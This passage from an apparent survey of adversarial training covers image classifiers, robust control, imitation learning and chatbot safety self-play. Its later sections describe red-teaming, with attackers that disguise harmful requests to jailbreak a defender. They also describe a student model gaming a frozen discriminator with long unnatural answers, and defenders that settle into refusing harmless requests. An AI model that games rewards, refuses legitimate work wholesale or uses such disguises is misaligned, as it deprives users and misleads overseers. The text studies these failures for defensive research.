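| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

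Accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal a lack of robustness, since two of the three highest scores belong to networks with none. The random start made one-step training work, and training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD using the same speed-ups. PGD still produced the most robust network.

Wong and colleagues think the weak attacks fail because they lack variety. FGSM from an unaltered image changes each pixel value by exactly ε, −ε or 0, and the network learns to resist only those amounts. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the successful perturbations tended to change pixel values by amounts in between. A step of 16/255 from a random start has a similar problem, because clipping then makes every change either ε or −ε.

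*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the mechanism as gradient masking. The classifier learns to distort its loss surface so that the gradient at the image no longer points towards a damaging perturbation. The single-step attack becomes harmless, but the classifier is not robust, because an attacker that takes several smaller steps can get around the distortion. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM jumps at about the thirteenth pass through the data, just as accuracy under ten-step PGD drops.

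A developer who measured accuracy only against the training attack would therefore mistake the collapse for a major improvement. The classifier is like a defender that always runs filter A against an attacker that can use only attack A. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch after each pass through the data, and they kept the network from just before accuracy against that attack dropped.

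Later methods try to prevent this collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several, including GradAlign, which keeps the loss gradients at unaltered and perturbed images similar, and N-FGSM, which strengthens the perturbation and drops the clipping. Others learn where to start the attack or reuse perturbations from earlier passes. The paper concludes that these methods don't adequately explain why the collapse happens. *SORA* (2026) still includes FGSM training as a baseline because the collapse remains a standard test for new methods.

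### Robust overfitting

Longer training can make a classifier less robust, even when the attack is strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the standard PGD training on CIFAR-10 and measured the error on perturbed test images throughout. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at the hundredth pass through the data, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%.

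They call this *robust overfitting*. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, where the classifier escapes a weak attack, the attack here stays strong, but the classifier learns to resist it on the specific training images. Training can then approach a solution of the game on those images while moving away from a solution of the game on new ones. Judged by the training loss, it appears to converge throughout.

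Early stopping improved robustness about as much as several years of new algorithms. TRADES, a method that balances ordinary and robust accuracy, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which was widely seen as a substantial improvement over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues showed that plain PGD training reaches 43.2% if it stops at the right time, and that TRADES deteriorates to 50.6% when training continues. Larger networks, smoother learning-rate schedules and standard regularisation didn't solve this problem. Adding unlabelled images was the only remedy that sometimes beat early stopping, but its results varied greatly from one training pass to the next. The best errors are slightly optimistic because they come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, whereas a developer would have to choose using separate validation images.

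### Whether the classifier and attacker have an equilibrium

Recomputing the attack gives the classifier a loss to descend, but doesn't guarantee that the two players have a Nash equilibrium. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker have no Nash equilibrium if the attacker is penalized even slightly for perturbing images.

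The proof concerns images close to the boundary between two classes. The best attack pushes these images across the boundary and leaves the others alone, since moving them would incur a penalty without any benefit. The strip on one side of the boundary then contains only images that came from the other class, so the classifier does best to change its label for that strip. But the old attack is no longer the best one against the new classifier, so the attacker changes too, and no classifier and attack are ever best responses to each other.

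The small penalty for changing an image is essential to ruling out an equilibrium. Without it, the attacker may as well push every image towards the boundary, including those it can't get across. In one example with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions, the best boundary then stays where it was and the game has an equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues' game has an equilibrium for a similar reason. There, the attacker shifts each unreliable feature until its average is the same in both classes, and the classifier ignores those features. The attacker gains nothing by shifting features that the classifier ignores, so any penalty would make it stop, and the classifier would then start using them again.

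Randomising helps in the general case, as it did with the filters. Pinot and colleagues proved that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. To build the mixture, they find the best attack on the original classifier and add a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. Each attack then works only when the classifier it was designed for is the one drawn. In a small illustration, the attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 points. Moving the boundary reduces this to 7, and choosing at random between two classifiers reduces the expected number to 6.5.

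The CIFAR-10 experiment is less convincing than the theorem. A mixture that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network 20% of the time had a robust accuracy of 55% under PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. But an attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first is as robust as the single network, this would leave the mixture with an accuracy of at most 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6%, even if the second network never made a mistake. The measured 55% is higher, so the attack used in the test was probably weaker than this one. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiment, but the size of the practical gain is doubtful.

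Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proved that the value of the game is then the same whichever side moves first. For any positive tolerance, there is a pair of mixed strategies from which neither player can gain more than that tolerance by changing only their own strategy.

Finding such a pair is difficult because the mixtures range over infinitely many classifiers and attacks. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids this by choosing a finite set of existing attacks and defences, tabulating their results against each other and solving the resulting game by linear programming. The resulting mixture is the best available against the listed attacks, but it has no guarantee against others. Randomising also gives little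 protection against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is above 99.9%.

### Giving the attacker a different objective

So far both players have used the same loss, which Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue is a mistake in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The real objective for both players is the classification error, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and so has no useful gradient. Training replaces it with a smooth *surrogate*, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. After suitable scaling, the surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so a defender that lowers it also limits the error, but an attacker that raises it may leave the error unchanged.

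Suppose a classifier chooses among ten classes. One perturbation makes it give 11% to the correct label, 9% to one wrong label and 10% to each of the others. The classifier is still right, though the loss is −ln 0.11, or about 2.2. Another perturbation makes it give 49% to the correct label and 51% to a wrong one. The classifier is now wrong, but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker that maximises the loss therefore chooses the first perturbation and fails to cause an error. This resembles the objection that Paulus and colleagues raised to zero-sum training for chatbots.

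Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for the defender but have the attacker maximise the *margin*, the classifier's score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The attacker does this separately for each wrong label, which takes nine searches per image with ten classes, and uses the perturbation that gives the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the classifier is wrong. If the true maximum is zero or below, no allowed perturbation can push a wrong label's score above the correct one. The new objective corrects the attacker's goal, but PGD-style searches may still miss the true maximum.

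The new objective seemed to prevent robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained network under ten-step PGD fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training, while that of a network trained with the margin attack fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the gap between the two final networks was only 1.5 percentage points. Early stopping removed almost all of the margin-trained network's advantage. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using the wrong surrogate, but they compared the training methods on only one type of network and one dataset. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument.

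The margin attack is also a good test. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 classifiers, it came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that takes many more steps. The best of these classifiers, from 2023, had a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack. That is well above the 45.8% from 2017, but a tiny perturbation could still fool the classifier on almost three images in ten.

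### Perturbing a language model from the inside

PGD can't change a word slightly, because words are discrete. But a language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. In *embedding-space adversarial training*, the attacker uses the same gradient loop to find a small perturbation to those numbers that makes a harmful reply more likely. The model then takes a training step towards refusing despite the perturbation. *Latent adversarial training* instead perturbs the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Developers usually train the model on harmless requests as well, because otherwise it could resist every perturbation by refusing everything.

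Perturbing embeddings takes much less computation than searching for an attack in words, which requires generating many prompts and scoring the replies. But the perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text. They can produce internal states that no prompt would, so training may make the model less useful in order to resist attacks that nobody could carry out. A real attacker can also rewrite the whole prompt, which may move the embeddings far outside the small region that training covered, so resistance to these perturbations doesn't establish resistance to text attacks. As with catastrophic overfitting, a developer needs to test the model with attacks that weren't used in training, including attacks written in ordinary words.

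## Adversaries in control and imitation learning

An image attack takes one short search, so training can repeat it at every step. An adversary that disturbs a robot has to choose a new force at every moment, and each choice affects where the robot goes next, so finding its best response is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Researchers therefore usually train the adversary alongside the controller instead of restarting it each time, which brings back the problems of two learners constantly adapting to each other.

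### Learning to walk while something pushes

*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, by Pinto and colleagues, alternates between training a controller and training an adversary that applies forces to the robot. The controller trains for a set number of updates while the adversary's policy stays frozen, then the adversary trains against the frozen controller. Both observe the robot's full state. The maximum force the adversary can apply determines how pessimistic the training is, and a maximum of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The adversary has to keep learning because the controller could overfit to a fixed adversary.

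In 2017 Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, training 50 controllers per task from different random starts. On the four harder tasks, average reward was higher than with ordinary training, even with no adversary pushing the robot. The gains were smaller among the best controllers. The best score rose from 5,093 to 5,444 for a running half-cheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 for a two-legged walker, but didn't improve on the other three tasks. The adversarially trained controllers also coped better when the robot's mass or the friction changed. Pinto and colleagues then froze each controller and trained a fresh adversary against it, a rough best-response test, and the adversarially trained controllers again did better than the ordinary ones.

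Later results were less favourable. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) tested several kinds of controller under the same disturbances. Adversarial training did slightly better when an outside force switched on and stayed on, but no method was clearly best. Ordinary PPO withstood short external shocks better.

### A control game with an exact solution

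Nobody knows the equilibrium for a simulated walker, so these experiments can't show whether training reached it. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied *linear-quadratic* games, where the equilibrium has an exact solution. In these games, the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' forces, and the cost is quadratic. One of their examples has a single state variable x, the system's distance from its target. With some signs changed for readability, it is

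$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t + 0.15w_t$$

The controller chooses u and the adversary chooses w. Each step costs the controller x² + u² − 2.0736w², and the adversary tries to raise the total. The last term charges the adversary for using force. At equilibrium both forces are proportional to the state, so write u = kx and w = ℓx. Each step then multiplies x by m = 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15ℓ, and the total cost from x = 1 is

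$$C(k, \ell) = \frac{1 + k^2 - 2.0736\,\ell^2}{1 - m^2}$$

This formula holds when m is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the state doesn't return to the target. The equilibrium is at k = 5.50 and ℓ = 0.88, where m is 0.36 and the cost is about 34.

The cost is neither convex in k nor concave in ℓ, but Zhang and colleagues note that every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. With the natural gradient updates they use, the Jacobian at this equilibrium has real, negative eigenvalues (about −4.5 and −13.9), so players who start nearby converge without circling, and the failures occur when players start further away.

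### How training destabilises the system

Suppose the controller starts at k = 4.6. Without a disturbance, m is 0.63 and the system settles quickly. If the controller then stays fixed while the adversary learns, the cost rises from 37 at ℓ = 0 to 51 at ℓ = 1 and 103 at ℓ = 2, and grows without limit as ℓ approaches 2.47, where m reaches 1. The adversary is penalized for the force it uses, but the harm it does grows faster than the penalty. It therefore has no best response to converge to, and in the simulation of Zhang and colleagues it moved straight toward the unstable region. This could seriously damage a real machine, and in a simulator learning can't continue because the cost is no longer well defined.

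To prevent this, the controller must make extra force unprofitable before it becomes destabilising. In this example, that means

$$0.15\sqrt{1 + k^2} < 1.44\,\big(1 - |2.7 - 0.45k|\big)$$

where 1.44 is the square root of 2.0736. Zhang and colleagues call the general version *robust stability*. It requires a standard measure of how much a system amplifies disturbances, the H∞ norm, to be below 1. Any k between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilises the undisturbed system, but only values between about 4.95 and 6.66 meet the stricter condition.

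A good starting point isn't enough if each player trains for too long against a frozen opponent. At k = 6.6, the controller meets the condition but overcorrects, so x changes sign at every step. The adversary's best response is ℓ = −2.56, which makes the overcorrection worse. If the adversary is then frozen while the controller learns, the controller correctly lowers k to reduce the cost, but k passes the equilibrium value of 5.50 and keeps falling. Below k = 3.55 the cost is negative, and it falls without limit as k approaches 2.92, where the system becomes unstable. This happens because the frozen adversary pushes in proportion to x and the penalty on each push is subtracted from the cost, so the controller can lower the cost by letting x grow.

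Balcan and colleagues found a similar problem with classifiers, where training fully on each attack made the weights flip back and forth. In control, the alternating schedule of the 2017 method can destabilize the system.

### A schedule that preserves stability

Zhang and colleagues solve this by training the adversary to its best response after each small step the controller takes. They proved that if the first controller is robustly stable and the steps are small enough, every later controller is also robustly stable. The controller converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of steps. In the example, with the largest step size the theorem allows, k goes from 6.6 to 5.78, then 5.66, then 5.59, and is within 0.01 of equilibrium after eight steps.

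A controller that starts outside the safe range must first be moved into it. Starting from k = 4.6, where the H∞ norm is 1.33, they adjusted k until the norm fell below 1. Even simultaneous updates with equal step sizes then converged. Such updates converged in most of their simulations with a robustly stable start, but they have no proof of convergence. Some schedules that gave the adversary several steps per controller step failed even from a robustly stable start.

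### Beyond linear systems

For more complicated robots, most remedies restrain the adversary or steady the controller's learning signal. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller when the system is hard to stabilise, and adds a constraint meant to keep the system stable during training. *Taming the Adversary* changes the objective to total cost divided by the total squared size of the disturbance, so an adversary gains nothing from extra force unless it does proportionate damage. *UACER* (2025) trains several networks to estimate the controller's future reward and takes their disagreement into account.

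An adversary can also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, argues that a zero-sum attacker may stop improving and that the controller then overfits to it. The paper instead gives its attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures, as in the chatbot game of Paulus and colleagues.

Proofs are easier when there are finitely many states and actions. The game then has a Nash equilibrium, and *minimax-Q* can learn its value. Minimax-Q stores a value for each state and pair of actions, and treats the choice at each state as a small zero-sum game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that it converges because each round of updates shrinks the error in the stored values, provided the learning rates fall at a suitable speed. Whether the controller needs to randomise depends on what the adversary can see. If the adversary chooses how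 to disturb each state before seeing the controller's action, the controller may need to randomise, as the defender in the filter game does. If the adversary can respond to each action separately, a deterministic controller is enough.

Neural networks can't store a separate value for every situation, and the theory for them is much less complete than for methods that can. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving program against simulated traffic, with a KL penalty that keeps the traffic realistic. It proves that alternating updates converge to the Nash equilibrium, but only in an idealised version of the game. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) gives guarantees for some structured models and lists convergence to equilibrium as an open problem.

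### Imitating an expert

In generative adversarial imitation learning, the attacker doesn't push the learner but tries to tell it apart from an expert. The learner π and the discriminator D share the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] - \lambda H$$

D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the learner, rather than the expert π_E, took action a in state s. The discriminator raises the objective and the learner lowers it, so the learner's reward for each action is −log D(s, a). H measures how random the learner's actions are, and λ sets the size of the bonus for randomness.

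Ho and Ermon showed that with a perfect discriminator, the first two terms measure how far the learner's distribution of state-action pairs is from the expert's. This matters because a learner that only copies the expert's action in each recorded state can drift. A small mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it makes larger mistakes. In their experiments, copying never got a simulated humanoid above 60% of the expert's performance, whereas adversarial imitation matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. But copying needed less expert data on a simple reaching task, and adversarial imitation needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert had.

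### Conditions for global convergence

Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, analysed a version in which the discriminator is a reward function r with parameters α:

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \; V(\pi_E, r_\alpha) - V(\pi_\theta, r_\alpha) - \psi(\alpha)$$

V is the total reward a policy earns, and ψ is a penalty on the reward function. The main condition is that the objective be strongly concave in α, which gives the discriminator a single best response. A penalty can make the objective strongly concave, but for a neural network it must be strong enough to outweigh the network's curvature. The reward must also change smoothly with α, and the influence of the environment's starting state must decay exponentially under any policy. The discriminator must also train almost to completion before each policy update,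 as the adversary does in the linear-quadratic schedule.

Under these conditions, the learner's worst-case loss has no bad local minima, at least when the policy stores each action's probability separately. The average loss over T updates approaches the global minimum at a rate of 1/√T for most of the algorithms studied, and 1/T for one with added regularisation. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples for the slowest algorithms and 1/ε² for the regularised one. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples compared with 10,000.

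These bounds apply to the average loss over training, so they guarantee that some policy produced during training is good, but not that the last one is. As with other penalties, a strong ψ makes convergence easier to prove but can leave the learner further from the expert.

### Why imitation oscillates

In practice, the learner's performance often swings up and down during training. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) used control theory to find out why. It proved that if λ is positive, the intended outcome isn't generally an equilibrium. In that outcome, the learner matches the expert and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator favours no action over another. The randomness bonus is then the only thing acting on the learner, and it pulls the learner away from the expert.

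This can't be the whole explanation, because Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one task. With λ = 0 the expert's policy is still a resting point, but the learner and discriminator may approach it slowly. In a continuous-time example with a single state, where the expert chooses evenly among 100 actions, they spiral towards the solution and get only about 12% closer with each turn. Adding a term k(1/2 − D) that pulls the discriminator's output towards 1/2, as in the theory of Luo and colleagues, raises this to 83% when k = 1.

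The full theoretical remedy corrects both the discriminator and the learner, and Luo and colleagues proved that it makes the intended outcome locally stable in a simplified one-step game. But correcting the learner requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find out. Their practical method therefore corrects only the discriminator, using the penalty (k/2)(D − 1/2)², and they acknowledge that it has no convergence guarantee.

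The penalty still worked well when added to an improved version of adversarial imitation, with four expert demonstrations and five random seeds per task. Training converged five times faster for a one-legged hopper and twice as fast for the half-cheetah. Performance swings shrank about tenfold for a four-legged robot and more than threefold for the walker. With the original algorithm, the penalty raised the four-legged robot's average return from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert, and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21. Values of k from 0.1 to 10 all helped. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) addresses the same instability by using a language model to search for better formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward.

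### Imitation for language models

The same game can train a small language model on a stronger model's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trained a discriminator to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above a student model's, and used the score as the student's reward. On the main test, with GPT-4o as the judge, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 and GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

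They also tried freezing the discriminator after training it. Within about 300 steps, the student had learned to raise its score with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. This is good evidence for co-training, but not for convergence of the last iterate, because they kept the saved model with the highest judge score and an acceptable answer length.

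The student and discriminator also need to start evenly matched. As a warm-up, Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers while training the discriminator to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered its score from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator winning too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0, slightly worse than training the student on the teacher's answers with no discriminator.

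A different problem arises once the student's answers are as good as the expert's, because the discriminator can then only guess, and its guesses give the student a random reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one model both to write answers and to act as a critic that compares them with an expert's. The critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and, in the best setting, 0.55 for declaring a tie, so a tie gave the higher expected reward whenever its chance of identifying the expert's answer was below 55%. On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy with this method and 38.6% without the tie option. A model of the same size trained by checking whether its answers were correct reached 50.9%.

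Removing the critic's memory of earlier answers did more harm, lowering accuracy to 35.4%. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a memory helps. The ideal discriminator scores an answer by the logarithm of the teacher's probability of giving it divided by the student's. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The reward for A then exceeds that for B by log 16, or 2.77. If half the discriminator's student examples come from earlier students that gave each answer equally often, the gap falls to 2.01, so the student's latest change affects its reward less.

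In their experiments, replacing half of each discriminator batch with older comparisons improved average results by 1 to 2 percentage points without extra discriminator training. The discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also trains its discriminator on a mixture of old and new answers so that it doesn't forget earlier ones. It shows the discriminator only model answers that have passed a correctness check, so that the discriminator learns how people write correct answers rather than how to spot wrong ones.

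## Language-model safety games and their useless equilibria

The defender in a safety game is a chatbot that learns only from its reward, unlike an imitation learner, which has an expert's behaviour to copy. If refusing every prompt earns as much reward as answering well, training can settle on a chatbot that always refuses. Whether this happens depends on the payoffs and on which prompts the defender receives.

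### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, with its safety training removed so that the attacker doesn't refuse to write attacks.

Each round starts with a seed request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Half the seeds are harmful, and the defender receives half of each kind unchanged. The attacker rewrites the rest before the defender sees them, making harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. The same model plays both roles with different instructions for each, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

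A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains h points for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains r points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses r for the reverse. The attacker receives the negative of this total, plus the terms for format and for keeping the seed's intent.

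Training then updates the same weights for both roles, using a variant of PPO with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Liu and colleagues found that normalising the rewards separately for each role was particularly important. Training on the game reward alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation, so their main version also trains on 30,000 everyday requests paired with the starting model's own answers.

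### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam concerns a simpler zero-sum game. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply, between 0 and 1 for a safe reply, and 0 for refusing any prompt.

At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's expected reward is at least 0 on every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The defender can always score 0 by refusing everything, so its overall expected reward at equilibrium is at least 0. If its expected reward on some prompt were below 0, the attacker could lower the overall reward by sending that prompt every time. The attacker would then gain by switching, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

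If the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, every reply is safe. If it chooses replies at random, the guarantee covers only their average score, as Wen and colleagues point out. For example, suppose a helpful answer to some prompt scores 0.5 and a harmful one scores −1. A defender that gives the helpful answer two-thirds of the time and the harmful one the rest of the time averages 0. A Nash equilibrium allows this if V is 0 and the attacker never sends that prompt. The subgame-perfect equilibrium that Wen and colleagues use rules it out because it requires a best reply to every prompt, so any reply the defender ever gives must score at least as well as a refusal.

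Real training will at best come close to an equilibrium. Suppose neither player could gain more than ε by switching. Refusing everything would score 0, so V is at least −ε. Sending a single prompt every time can't push the reward more than ε below V, so the expected reward on any prompt is at least −2ε. On a prompt where no reply scores above 0, the expected reward is at most minus the probability of harm, which gives

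$$P(\text{harm}) \le 2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, the defender gives a harmful reply to such a prompt at most 2% of the time. That may still be too often, since someone who submits the prompt 100 times could have up to an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. On prompts where a helpful answer can score 0.5, good answers can offset bad ones, so up to 35% of replies could be harmful with the same ε.

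### Safer defenders that refuse more

Liu and colleagues tested their defenders on disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The "ordinary examples" in the table are the 30,000 everyday requests.

| Defender | Attack success rate | Compliance with disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no safety training | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Meta's official safety-trained model | 67.5% | 98.4% |
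| Trained on fixed attacks | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 24.0% | 80.6% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of 65.5% is for self-play that includes ordinary examples, measured against training on fixed attacks without them. When both methods include the examples, self-play lowers the attack success rate from 43.2% to 24.0%, a reduction of 44%, but it also lowers compliance from 89.4% to 80.6%. Leaving aside Meta's model, every drop in attack success in the table comes with a drop in compliance, so it is hard to tell how much self-play improved the defender's judgement and how much it just made it quicker to refuse.

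Results look better in later experiments with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Self-play cut the attack success rate of the 14-billion-parameter model from 74.2% to 24.7%, while compliance fell only from 99.2% to 95.2%. Training on fixed attacks left the attack success rate at 56.4%. But self-play also made the model worse at conversation, lowering its win rate on a standard benchmark from 36.9% to 21.4%. Adding ordinary examples to the training brought the win rate back to 36.6% but raised the attack success rate to 41.9%.

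Training used only single prompts but gave some protection against attacks spread over several turns. The success rate of these attacks fell from 76% to 42% for the official Llama model, but only from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Co-training also helped the attacker. Its prompts were 21.8% more semantically diverse than those of an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. The attacker trained alone relied on a few themes whatever the seed prompt, and only about half of its rewrites kept the seed prompt's intent. Defenders trained on fixed attacks became almost perfectly harmless against those attacks faster than the self-play defenders did, but they did worse on most tests with new attacks.

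### Why refusing everything can be an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) objects that the theorem also holds for defenders nobody would want. For example, suppose the defender scores 0 for a refusal, −1 for a harmful reply and 0.5 for a useful answer to a harmless request. The attacker chooses whether to send a harmful or a harmless request, and the table gives the defender's score.

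| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answers everything | −1 | 0.5 |

If the defender refuses everything and the attacker sends only harmful requests, the game is at equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy. The attacker can't push the score below 0, and the defender can't raise it above 0 on harmful requests. The same is true if the defender refuses only harmful requests. This ideal defender would do better on harmless requests than one that refuses everything, but the attacker has no reason to send any.

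Refusing is not the best reply to a harmless request, so subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out a defender that refuses everything. This doesn't help much in training, because a defender learns only from the prompts it receives.

A more practical solution is to make a fixed share s of the prompts harmless, whatever the attacker prefers. Refusing everything still scores 0, but refusing only harmful requests now averages 0.5s, so for any s above 0 the useless defender would gain by switching and is no longer at equilibrium. But s can't be tiny. If 2% of prompts are harmless, switching gains only 0.01, so refusing everything is still an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.01. If half are harmless, switching gains 0.25.

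Self-RedTeam already does this in training. Half its seed prompts are harmless, and its reward penalises the defender for refusing them. The objection therefore applies more to the theorem's simplified game than to the game used in training.

Yet their defenders still refused many harmless requests, perhaps because the requests were disguised. Suppose the defender can't tell what a prompt is for, and prompts like it are harmless with probability b. Answering scores 0.5b − (1 − b) on average, which is above 0 only if b is more than 2/3. If the attacker could disguise harmful and harmless requests perfectly, and half were harmless, the defender would do best to refuse every disguised prompt. The version without private reasoning behaved a little like this, complying with 92.4% of undisguised harmless requests but only 47.0% of disguised ones.

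### When both roles share weights

Sharing weights creates another problem, which is easiest to see in the game f = xy. Suppose a single number θ serves as both x and y. The defender's gradient moves θ by −θ and the attacker's moves it by +θ, so the two cancel and training stays wherever it started, however exploitable that point is.

The conflict in a language model is less extreme. When the defender earns a positive reward, the update makes its reply more likely and the attacker's prompt less likely, and a successful attack does the reverse. Each change is right for its role, but both act on the same weights. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model ends up at a compromise they call *self-consistency*, where the attacker doesn't press the defender hard enough to expose new weaknesses.

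Their algebra shows that the roles can interfere but not by how much, since a large network may keep the roles mostly separate when each has its own instructions. Liu and colleagues did see some interference when their attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks. They describe this as a safety feature that emerged in training, but the refusals also give the defender less to learn from.

### Separate adapters

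As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose *Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play*. It freezes the original model and trains two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour, one for each role. The defender's updates then can't change the attacker's weights. Each role still affects the other through its prompts or replies, as it should. Training the adapters takes little compute. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest adapter added 250 million weights, or about 2%, and a full run took five hours on three GPUs.

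The comparison gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. The first two rows of results show attacks on the original Qwen model. In the last two rows, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Target | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
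| Self-RedTeam | Separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The attacks on the original model are better evidence of attacker strength than cross-play, because both attackers had the same target. In cross-play, a high success rate could mean either a strong attacker or a weak defender. But the comparison on the original model doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model, whereas the new method trains only adapters, and there was no control in which both roles shared one adapter.

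The defenders' results depended on the model's size. With 3 billion parameters, separate adapters reduced the attack success rate on disguised WildJailbreak requests from 94.9% to 72.1%, compared with 88.5% for Self-RedTeam. With 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven measures of resistance to harmful requests, including WildJailbreak, where its attack success rate was 66.1%, compared with 70.6% for the adapters. On one set of plainly worded harmful requests, the adapter defender did slightly worse than the original model. If shared weights were Self-RedTeam's main limitation, separate adapters should have outperformed it at this size too.

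Training with adapters also sometimes collapsed. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the defender worked normally after 50 steps. By step 100, it complied with only 3.2% of harmless requests on one benchmark, and the attack success rate against it on WildJailbreak was 100%. The collapse was hard to predict because adapters with the same settings gave the best published results for the 3-billion and 14-billion models. Collapsed models typically produced nonsense, such as long strings of exclamation marks.

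### Rewarding the attacker for deception

Paulus and colleagues, who call their method AdvGame, also focus on nonsense in their argument against zero-sum rewards. The table shows who wins under each design when the defender replies to a disguised harmful request.

| Reply | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Harmful answer | Loses | Wins | Wins |
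| Gibberish | Loses | Wins | Loses |

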